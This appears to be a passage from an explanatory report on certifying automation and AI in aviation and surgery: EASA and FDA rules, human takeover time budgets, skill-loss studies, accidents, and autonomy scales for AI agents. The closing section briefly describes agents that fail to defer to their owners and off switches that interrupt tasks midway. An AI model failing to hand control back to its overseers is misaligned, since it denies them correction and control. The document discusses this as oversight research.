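e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

A test fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would need about 857 years to fly 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then changed the software, they would also have to argue that the earlier hours still counted. Simulators can add hours cheaply, but only in conditions that someone has thought to simulate.

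Manufacturers instead test the parts and calculate the failure rate of the whole. Suppose one channel of a landing system gives wrong guidance once in 100,000 hours. Manufacturers can demonstrate that rate with only about 300,000 failure-free hours from laboratory tests and service records. If two such channels fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit.

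As with EASA's delegated oversight, the benefit depends on independence. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as water in a shared equipment bay, the joint rate is at least 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. Engineers therefore separate the channels' power supplies and wiring, and look for any other cause of failure they share. The rules also prohibit designs in which a single failure, however unlikely, could be catastrophic.

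Software doesn't fit this calculation because it doesn't wear out. An error is present from the start and appears whenever an input triggers it, so two copies of the same program will fail together. Regulators ask for evidence that the developers worked in a way that finds errors, rather than for a failure rate, and the assurance level determines how much evidence they need. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. Someone other than the developer must verify 30 of those objectives at Level A, but only 2 at Level D. Meeting them all doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion, though airliners with such software have a good safety record.

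Neural networks undermine some of this evidence. At the higher levels, developers have to show that their tests exercised every part of the program's structure, since an untested branch could hide an error. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

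### How EASA adjusts its demands for AI

EASA's 2024 guidance scales its objectives by AI level and assurance level. Some objectives apply to every system from AI level 1A to 2B, others start at 1B or 2A, and some apply only at 2B. The assurance level determines whether a developer should meet an objective, should meet it with an independent check, or may choose whether to meet it.

A 1A system at assurance level C therefore needs more rigorous evidence about the model than a 2B system at level D, but the 2B system has to meet more objectives about how people and the machine work together.

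For aircraft, EASA's guidance will also initially limit models trained on labelled examples to assurance levels C and D, and models that learn from unlabelled data to level D, because there is a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives. The imagined altitude aid would probably fall within these limits, but the engine aid wouldn't if a wrong answer could lead to a catastrophic failure.

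The limit appears to be one step stricter for air traffic control, which has its own assurance levels. The guidance matches aircraft level C with software level 2 for air traffic systems, but it accepts level C and excludes software level 2.

A developer can't get around the limit by adding a conventional monitor to bring a neural network's level down to C. In conventional design, two independent parts can share a catastrophic function, with one developed to level A and the other only to C, but EASA doesn't allow this kind of reduction for items within a machine-learning component.

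If developers can't fully explain or verify a model, EASA wants them to consider extra protection, such as a monitor that checks the model's outputs and switches to a traditional system. This protection can make up for gaps in the evidence about the model, but it can't replace the safety assessment. EASA thinks systems with a higher AI level or criticality are more likely to need it.

One of the FAA's low-risk pilot projects, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes, was very close to the imagined altitude aid. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that Collins chose this function because it was at level D and the pilot made every decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence needed to show compliance, and the requirements for the network were not reduced on the grounds that it was only one part of a larger system.

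A joint industry standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to bring the two regulators' demands together. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first release in mid-2026, for levels C and D only, because the working group hadn't agreed on guidance for A and B. They report that the FAA was concerned about the draft's emphasis on development processes and wanted more evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

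### From guidance to European rules

EASA's concept papers bind developers only through a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which requires applicants to show that they comply with each applicable objective and to plan their development accordingly.

General rules are coming because of the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that sets requirements for high-risk AI. Article 108 of the Act amends EU aviation law so that future aviation rules have to take these requirements into account, rather than imposing them directly on aircraft. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divides it into a general framework, accepted ways of complying with that framework, changes for the areas of aviation that the Act names, and changes for other areas. It lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling.

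EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Its specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics and, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, are for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would classify systems by their authority and also by safety impact, which it already uses for conventional systems. The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be. It would also bar safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers would have to train any update offline and introduce it through a controlled change.

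The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited". This objection applies to the classification itself, because a category for systems that make decisions implies that a regulator may approve one, however strict the conditions.

The consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. When EASA described its work to Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed NPA 2025-07 and the proposed third edition of the concept paper, but did not mention an adopted rule or the second proposal. A developer with an AI system for an aircraft therefore still has to agree on the requirements with EASA for each project.

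### The FDA's classes and routes

The US system for medical devices starts from three risk classes.

| Class | Example | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|
| I, low risk | A scalpel | No FDA review before sale |
| II, moderate risk | The da Vinci robot | 510(k), or De Novo for a new kind of device |
| III, high risk | A replacement heart valve | Premarket approval |

In the *510(k)* route, named after a section of the law, the manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must use data to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most surgical robots on the US market got there through this route.

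*De Novo* is for devices with low or moderate risk and no suitable predicate. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type and sets special controls for it, such as particular tests. Manufacturers can then use the device as a predicate for later ones. AquaBeam, the prostate robot, took this route in 2017, and its successor Hydros then needed only a 510(k).

*Premarket approval* is the most demanding route. The manufacturer has to provide valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device is reasonably safe and effective, and can't rely on a comparison with an older product.

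The FDA's device classes do not formally depend on autonomy level. Da Vinci, which the surgeon steers, and TSolution One, which mills bone by itself, are both in Class II, and both were cleared through the 510(k) route. A replacement heart valve has no autonomy and is in Class III. In 2018 the FDA put IDx-DR in Class II through the De Novo route, although this software detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image.

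FDA reviewers ask instead what the device is for, who will use it and on which patients. For a bone-milling robot, they would want to know how far the cutter can stray from the plan, whether it stops when the bone moves, and whether surgeons in a usability test notice and correct problems. The FDA also expects more detailed software documentation if a failure could cause death or serious injury. These documentation levels serve a similar purpose to assurance levels in aviation, but there are far fewer of them.

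Giving more decisions to the machine can still change the regulatory route. Suppose a manufacturer wanted to sell a robot that clips and cuts the cystic duct by itself, as SRT-H did in the laboratory. The manufacturer could name da Vinci as the predicate, since surgeons use it for the same operation. But reviewers would have to ask how the robot recognises the duct and what it does when the anatomy is unusual, questions that don't arise when a surgeon steers the robot. The FDA would probably require De Novo or premarket approval.

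The human role does formally affect one regulatory decision, which is whether software counts as a medical device. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a device, provided the doctors can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exclusion, so a program that plans a bone cavity from a scan is still a device.

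The FDA has no equivalent of the one-in-a-billion limit and instead weighs a device's probable benefits against its risks. Harm is also much more common in surgery than in aviation, so direct evidence of safety is more practical to collect. By the zero-failure calculation, a trial for bile duct injuries would need 998 operations, which is expensive but possible. Even so, fewer than half of the robots cleared from 2015 to 2023 had clinical test data.

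### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), based mainly on how invasive they are, how long they stay in the body and how much harm they could do. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. Robots certified under the previous rules can generally stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their manufacturers have met the transition conditions.

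One of the classification rules comes close to classifying devices by autonomy. A device that treats patients is in Class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats them. The regulation's examples are closed-loop systems, which adjust treatment according to their own measurements, and automated external defibrillators. A robot that identified a tumour and chose how much tissue to remove might fall under this rule, but a milling robot that follows an approved plan wouldn't.

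The AI Act adds requirements for devices that contain AI. As adopted in 2024, it treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer must then manage the quality of its training data and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight, among other duties. Device law already requires risk management and technical documentation, so the main additions concern data, logging and oversight. A robot with only conventional software may fall outside the Act.

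The Act also requires human oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. But it contains no scale of autonomy, so the manufacturer and the notified body have to decide how much oversight a more autonomous robot needs.

The duties for AI in regulated products were due to begin on 2 August 2027 but will now begin on 2 August 2028. The European Commission (2025) proposed amending the Act in November 2025, and The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change entered into force on 27 July 2026.

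### Whether autonomy level should be a legal category

The best argument for a legal category is that moving a decision from a person to a machine changes what the manufacturer has to prove. When a surgeon steers a robot, the surgeon's training is part of the reason to trust the result, but if the robot chooses where to cut, the manufacturer has to show that the robot's choices can be trusted.

Comparing each new robot with a predicate device can also hide a gradual change. One robot might hold the camera automatically, the next might also pass the needle, and a third might sew a whole row of stitches, yet each could look much like the one before. The FDA's test for new kinds of questions should catch the important step, but only if a reviewer recognises it. A declared autonomy level would make the step visible and help regulators compare accidents across products.

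However, tying safety requirements to levels gives manufacturers an incentive to keep their robots just below a boundary. In the rabbit experiment, the robot stayed at Level 2 because the surgeon pressed a key before each phase. If Level 3 required a large clinical trial, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a similar button to almost any robot, even though surgeons who pressed it out of habit would add little protection. The scales are also too unsettled for use in law, since different writers place bone milling anywhere from Level 2 to Level 4.

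Strict rules based on the level alone could also slow down useful automation. An emergency landing system with learned software would be at EASA's highest level because it doesn't need a pilot, which is also why it could save lives. Such rules would make the system harder to approve than an advisory aid that can mislead a healthy crew.

EASA has a better criterion, which is that assurance should match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. It applies this to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks all of its output, but it does if people rely on the output unchecked. Assessing reliance would reveal when someone presses a key to accept output out of habit, which an autonomy level can't show. Reliance is harder to establish than a level, because someone has to observe whether people really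 check.

Regulators would do better to require manufacturers to declare who monitors, proposes, chooses and acts. That declaration would determine which questions regulators ask about the human role, while the severity of a possible failure should still determine how strong the evidence has to be. Regulators would then ask the same questions about how pilots check suggestions from the altitude aid and the engine aid, but only the engine aid would need the evidence required when a failure could be catastrophic.

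## Checking that the human supervisor can do the job

The argument that the engine aid is safe depends partly on the pilots who check its suggestions, and the argument for the milling robot depends partly on the surgeon with a foot on its pedal. In each case, the developer is claiming that these people will notice a failure and respond correctly in time. Engineers can test that claim before relying on it, as they would test a pump.

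### The time budget

A supervisor who has to step in must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act. The times for these four stages have to fit a budget:

notice + understand + decide + act < time available

The time available to the supervisor starts when the failure begins, not when the alarm sounds. It ends at the last moment when the supervisor can still prevent the harm, which is usually before the harm occurs because machines take time to respond.

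Two examples with invented figures show how the budget works. In the first, an airliner is approaching a runway at 137 knots when the autothrottle stops maintaining speed, and the aircraft loses 1 knot a second. Suppose it can't climb away once it is below 112 knots. It will reach that speed in 25 seconds, but the engines need 8 seconds to reach full thrust, so the pilots have 17 seconds to act.

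In the second, a robot is peeling a gallbladder off the liver when a small artery starts to bleed. The robot stops, but the artery keeps bleeding. The surgeon has 15 seconds to take control of the robot's arms and clamp the artery before blood hides it. This takes 5 seconds, plus another 8 if the surgeon's handles don't match the position of the arms and have to be lined up.

| Seconds | Pilot watching the speed | Pilot looking at the runway | Surgeon, handles not matched | Surgeon, handles matched |
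|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Understand | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Decide | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Act | 1 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 19 | 20 | 12 |
| Available | 17 | 17 | 15 | 15 |

An alert might help the pilot who is looking at the runway, because that pilot loses time by noticing late. An alert set to sound at 10 knots below the target speed comes after 10 seconds. If the pilot takes 1 second to register it, the total is 10 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 18 seconds, which is still too long. Setting the alert at 5 knots below the target reduces the total to 13 seconds. An alert would hardly help the surgeon, who notices the blood almost at once. The surgical robot's developer should instead keep the handles matched to the arms throughout the operation.

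Average times aren't enough for this calculation. If supervisors need 12 seconds on average but one in ten needs 25, the pilots' time budget is too short at least 10% of the time. The sum is also valid only if each stage succeeds, and a supervisor who misunderstands the problem may act quickly and make it worse.

### Experiments on taking over

More automation tends to improve performance while the automation works and worsen performance after it fails. This was the main result of a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues, which relied mostly on experiments with students. The reviewers ranked the conditions in each of 18 experiments by degree of automation, then correlated that ranking with rankings of the results. The correlation can range from +1, when the two rankings agree completely, to −1, when they are exactly opposite.

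With more automation, routine performance tended to be better (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments), but performance tended to be worse after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine). People's awareness of the situation also tended to be worse with more automation (−0.29), although two of the 11 experiments that measured it found the opposite.

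The reviewers found the sharpest decline where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, roughly the boundary between EASA's Levels 1A and 1B. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the result gives limited support for keeping people involved in decisions.

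Experienced pilots can also have trouble without their usual automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with different combinations of automation, and a second pilot carried out their instructions but didn't point out problems or suggest solutions.

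The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well. They could still read the instruments and steer, even though only two reported at least sometimes practising with both the autopilot and the flight director off. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight. When they navigated without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

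The researchers also introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them.

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

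A stall is a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. In the third failure, half the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Almost all the pilots had noticed the problem, so a test that measured only how fast they noticed it would have greatly overstated their ability to deal with it. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

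About every two minutes, the experimenters also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of the answers were about something other than the flight, compared with about 7% when the pilots flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that people lose skills when they stop following what the automation does, but it doesn't prove it. The experiment had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. A real co-pilot would also have caught some of the errors.

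Partial automation caused a different problem. When the pilots abandoned an approach while steering by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 without the flight director. Speed errors were also common in the arrival phase, and Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots there didn't fully understand how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off.

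### Skill loss among doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for polyps, which are growths on the lining of the large bowel. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspected polyps on the live video, and the doctor decides what to do about them. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

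In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that this rate fell in unassisted examinations after four Polish centres introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the software was introduced. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

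The study was observational and did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so differences in the patients, the season or something else could explain part of the drop. The review treats the result as an early signal, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the use of such software, also urges caution.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used the AI software, while they used it and after they stopped. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this doesn't require a laboratory result. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. Three of them improved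 and three got worse.

The two results can be reconciled. The Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their trial also doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a drop from 28.3% to about 23%.

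Both studies show that a hospital can measure its doctors' unassisted performance from ordinary records, and any hospital that would fall back on a doctor working without the machine has reason to do so. Neither study shows whether a surgeon who relies on a milling robot can still cut a cavity by hand, because finding polyps is mostly a visual task.

### Three accidents

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French investigation authority BEA, shows how a sudden handover can fail even when the crew react at once. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

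| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| A few seconds | The co-pilot at the controls takes over and pulls the nose up |
| About 10 seconds | Both co-pilots say that they have lost the speed readings |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again, after sounding briefly earlier |
| About 90 seconds | The captain returns from his rest break |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

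BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by the time the captain returned. Still, the co-pilots had far longer to respond to the stall warning than the few seconds designers expected a crew to take. They noticed the problem and acted, but never understood that the aircraft was stalling.

The cockpit made this hard to understand. No message identified the faulty speed readings as the cause of the other failures. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data behind the stall warning, and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the data became valid and the warning restarted. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up.

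The crew's training hadn't prepared them for this either. They had practised approaching a stall at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. Their simulator session on unreliable speed readings included none of the messages that filled the screen that night. Other crews who heard a stall warning after losing their speed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss it, so BEA didn't treat the reaction as unique to this crew.

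In the Asiana crash at San Francisco in 2013, the pilots misunderstood which mode their automation was in, though nothing had broken. The captain at the controls was training on the Boeing 777. He told US investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to prevent the speed from falling too low, but he had unintentionally put it in a mode where it didn't. An instructor and a third pilot were also in the cockpit and could have noticed the falling speed.

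A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before the impact, roughly the last moment when the aircraft could still have climbed away, so the pilots had almost no time to understand the problem and respond. The investigators found that Boeing's documents and the airline's training didn't explain the autothrottle's behaviour well enough. They also criticised the airline for encouraging full use of automation and giving pilots few chances to fly by hand.

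The Boeing 737 MAX crashes followed from the mistaken assumption that pilots would quickly counter an unwanted nose-down push from MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the push but not the sensor failure that caused it in the accidents. The accident crews therefore had to recognize the push among other effects of the failure that the test pilots hadn't faced, including a shaking control column and alerts about speed and altitude.

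The Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 had the same fault on its previous flight. That crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, eventually turned off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. The next crew countered MCAS's push more than 20 times but didn't turn off the motor. Their manuals didn't mention MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines crew, who crashed in March 2019, did turn off the motor, but the first officer reported that adjusting the tail by hand wasn't working. Even supervisors who know what to do may be unable to do it if the aircraft is flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand.

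### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Airliners must have at least two pilots, partly so that each can check the other, and manufacturers would like this requirement reduced. With *extended minimum crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone for long periods of the cruise while the other rested. With *single-pilot operations*, the airliner would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

EASA cited industry needs and possible gains in safety and efficiency as reasons for studying both ideas. A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the research. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes simulator experiments on pilots' workload, situational awareness and decisions, in normal flight and when systems failed. EASA's *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”* covers grogginess after waking, as well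 as fatigue and boredom.

Sleep inertia matters because the resting pilot is the lone pilot's backup. On Flight 447, the captain took about 90 seconds to reach the cockpit and then had to make sense of an emergency whose start he had missed. A pilot who has been asleep could need longer. The pilot at the controls must therefore be able to handle the first minutes of any emergency alone, or the aircraft must stay safe without anyone's help.

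The study concluded in June 2025 that researchers can't currently show that extended minimum crew operations are as safe as flying with a normal crew, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the unsolved problems include pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

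The headline of that article goes further than the finding, because a lack of proof that a reduced crew is safe enough doesn't mean it never can be. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* also carries a notice that its opinions are those of the contractor, not the agency. But the result is a good reason not to approve reduced-crew flights yet, because anyone who wants to remove a pilot should have to show that the remaining one can cope.

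Pilots' organisations had opposed the idea before the study ended. In a position paper, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that the plan would remove safety professionals from the cockpit and stretch the limits on working hours by having pilots rest during the flight. After the result, pilots' associations said it validated their concerns but was "not a final verdict", in a statement that Aviationline published as *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

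Manufacturers haven't given up on single-pilot flight. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes EASA's decision as a temporary pause and says Airbus is likely to continue its research. Airlines could save on salaries and pilots could lose jobs, so experiments independent of both are especially useful.

### The case for more automation

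This evidence does not show that people would do better without automation. In the 747 simulator, pilots who used the full automation never left their assigned course during the arrival and strayed from their assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases. When they steered by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, they strayed in 11. In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors found larger polyps in 39.5% of examinations with the software, compared with 31.9% before they had it.

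*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of such software, reports that many randomised trials have also found that doctors using it detect more adenomas and miss fewer. The gain is clearest for very small polyps, and doctors don't yet know whether finding more of these prevents deaths from cancer.

Loss of skill has to be weighed against such gains. Suppose software raises a doctor's detection rate by 5 percentage points while it is on, but routine use lowers the rate by 6 points when the software is off. Patients gain on average if the software is on in more than about 55% (6/11) of examinations. A hospital where the software rarely fails might reasonably accept some loss of skill, while a doctor who also works at a clinic without it would have more reason to worry.

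A similar calculation shows how good a supervisor has to be. Suppose crews flying by hand make 20 dangerous errors in a million flights. With automation they make only 2, but the automation fails on 100 of those flights, and crews mishandle a share *p* of the failures. Automation is safer if

2 + 100*p* < 20, so *p* < 0.18

The crews therefore have to handle at least 82% of the failures. If the automation failed on only 10 flights in a million, it would be safer even if the crews handled none of them, since 2 + 10 = 12 is less than 20. Making the automation more reliable can thus do more good than training the supervisor, provided its failure rate is known and not just assumed.

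Air France 447 supports both this argument and the opposite one. The Airbus's flight-control software would normally have prevented the stall, but that protection depended on the speed readings and disappeared when they failed. One response is to train pilots better to fly without the protection. Another is to keep it working for longer, which is why some newer airliners can estimate their speed from other sensors. Doing both would make a sudden handover less likely and prepare pilots better if one happened.

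### Testing the supervisor

A developer can test the claim about the supervisor in a simulator or, for some surgical work, on a model or animal tissue:

1. Choose people who resemble the future supervisors, including the less experienced ones.
2. Let the system work normally for long enough that their attention can drift.
3. Introduce a failure without announcing it, together with every alarm and false reading it would cause in real use.
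4. Measure when the person notices, understands, decides and acts.
5. Check whether the action made the situation safe.

The fourth step needs several sources of data. An eye tracker can show when a pilot first looks at the falling speed, and the controls record when the pilot acts. Understanding is harder to time, so the researchers may have to ask the pilot afterwards and compare the answer with the recording.

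An unannounced failure surprises each person only once, so a developer needs many participants rather than many trials with a few. By the formula used for the surgical robots, 16 crews in a row would have to handle the failure successfully to show with 95% confidence that crews mishandle fewer than 18% of such failures. People who know they are being tested are also likely to be more alert than on an ordinary working day, so if they barely meet a budget in the simulator, they will probably miss it in service.

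Training should cover the skills the fallback needs. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice in navigation and diagnosing failures, and some more flying without the flight director. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, for example by making their own rough estimate of when to start the descent and comparing it with the computer's. But they doubt that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

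Robots can leave surgeons with little practice at operating by hand. If a surgeon does 100 hip operations a year with a milling robot that fails in one operation in 50, they will finish only about two by hand. The hospital could schedule more manual operations, but that would be hard to justify if the robot gives better results. Practising on artificial bone would avoid this conflict, as long as the exercises include taking over from a half-milled cavity.

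Workload limits have to cover too little work as well as too much. A hospital or airline can set a maximum number of alerts an hour, and a maximum time that someone may watch an uneventful process without a break or another task. The takeover trials can help set both limits if some participants face the failure after ten minutes and others after two hours. If the second group takes 8 seconds longer to respond and the time budget allows only 5 extra seconds, two hours is too long.

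If the supervisors fail the test and the developers can't fix the problem with an earlier alert, a slower machine or an automatic fallback, the safety assessment shouldn't count the supervisors as protection against the failure they were tested on, even if the autonomy level includes human supervision.

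## Grading AI agents by the same procedure

An AI agent, usually built on a language model, might read a company's files, write a program, run it and email the result. Its supervisor is usually the user, who may have had no training in supervising it. Researchers have proposed many autonomy scales for agents since 2023. Nearly all rate the human role and a few also rate the task, but they hardly cover the environment.

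### Scales based on the human role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name their five levels after what the user does.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs every action | |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any point | OpenAI's Operator, despite its name |
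| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, meets a high risk or needs approval | Devin, a coding agent |
| L5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch | Voyager, which plays Minecraft |

Their running example keeps the model, its tools and its environment the same and changes only the user's role, so the designer chooses the level. They leave difficult questions open, including how to prevent meaningless approvals at L4, the same problem as a surgeon who presses a key out of habit, and what happens at L5 after someone uses the off switch. The switch is an override but not a fallback, so an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records may leave half of them on each of two servers.

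An older scale uses some of the same words to describe the AI instead of the user. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). They rated a system's performance and the range of things it can do, and treated autonomy as a separate choice that people make when they deploy the system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, reproduces their autonomy levels. At Level 2 the AI is a consultant that takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it, and at Level 3 it is an equal collaborator. For Feng and colleagues, the *user* is the consultant, and the agent leads. A "consultant-level agent" could therefore be one that waits to be called on or one that runs the project.

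In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) assign an agent a higher level when the user gives less input and the developers write less of the code. They argue that risk grows with autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), written for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. Used alone, that rule would have the same weakness as in surgery and aviation, because an L5 agent that tidies up meeting notes can do less damage than an L2 agent that edits the payroll.

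*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) proposes levels AL0 to AL4 for software development. It defines them by four kinds of authority and matches them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale.

### Scales that include the agent's abilities

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) proposes six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks by itself. An L3 agent can also recognise that a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents in its study at L2. These agents sent email, ran commands and managed files, but couldn't reliably recognise when they should defer to their owner.

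Of the five user roles, the L4 approver relies on the agent to ask for help, but the role's definition doesn't guarantee that the agent can tell when it needs help. If a team makes the user of an agent like those in *Agents of Chaos* an approver, the user may wait for a request that never comes. That would be over-trust, the opposite of NASA's caution with its Mars rovers.

The top levels also differ. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng and colleagues list existing systems at L5. Both can be right. Feng and colleagues require only that the user's role be limited to monitoring and the off switch, which is easy to arrange in a computer game. Mirsky's L5 requires full autonomy in all conditions, and no surgical robot or airliner comes close to meeting that requirement either.

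Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) is the proposal most like ALFUS. It describes an agent by its autonomy, efficacy (how far it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, and combines the four into a profile instead of a single level. Efficacy is related to the environment but doesn't measure its difficulty. For example, an agent that may delete any file in a folder has great power over that folder, even if the folder is a simple environment to work in.

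*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues, 2024) proposes scoring an agent's impact and oversight from the code that connects the model to its tools, so a team can score an agent without running it. The code can show that the agent has to ask for approval, but not whether the user reads the request.

| Scale | Task | Environment | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
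| Levels of AGI | Range and quality of the system's performance | No | Yes, separately |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Variety of tasks, listed separately | A list of spaces where an agent can operate | Yes |
| Mirsky | No | Only at the top, where L5 covers "all conditions" | Yes, with the agent's ability to hand over |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity and generality | Partly, through efficacy | Yes |
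| Stein and colleagues | No | Partly, through impact | Yes |

### The levels behind Anthropic's index

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has applied a scale of this kind to its own research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The levels come from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divided the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Epoch AI called this a first attempt.

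Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the definitions that Anthropic used:

- At AL0, AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.
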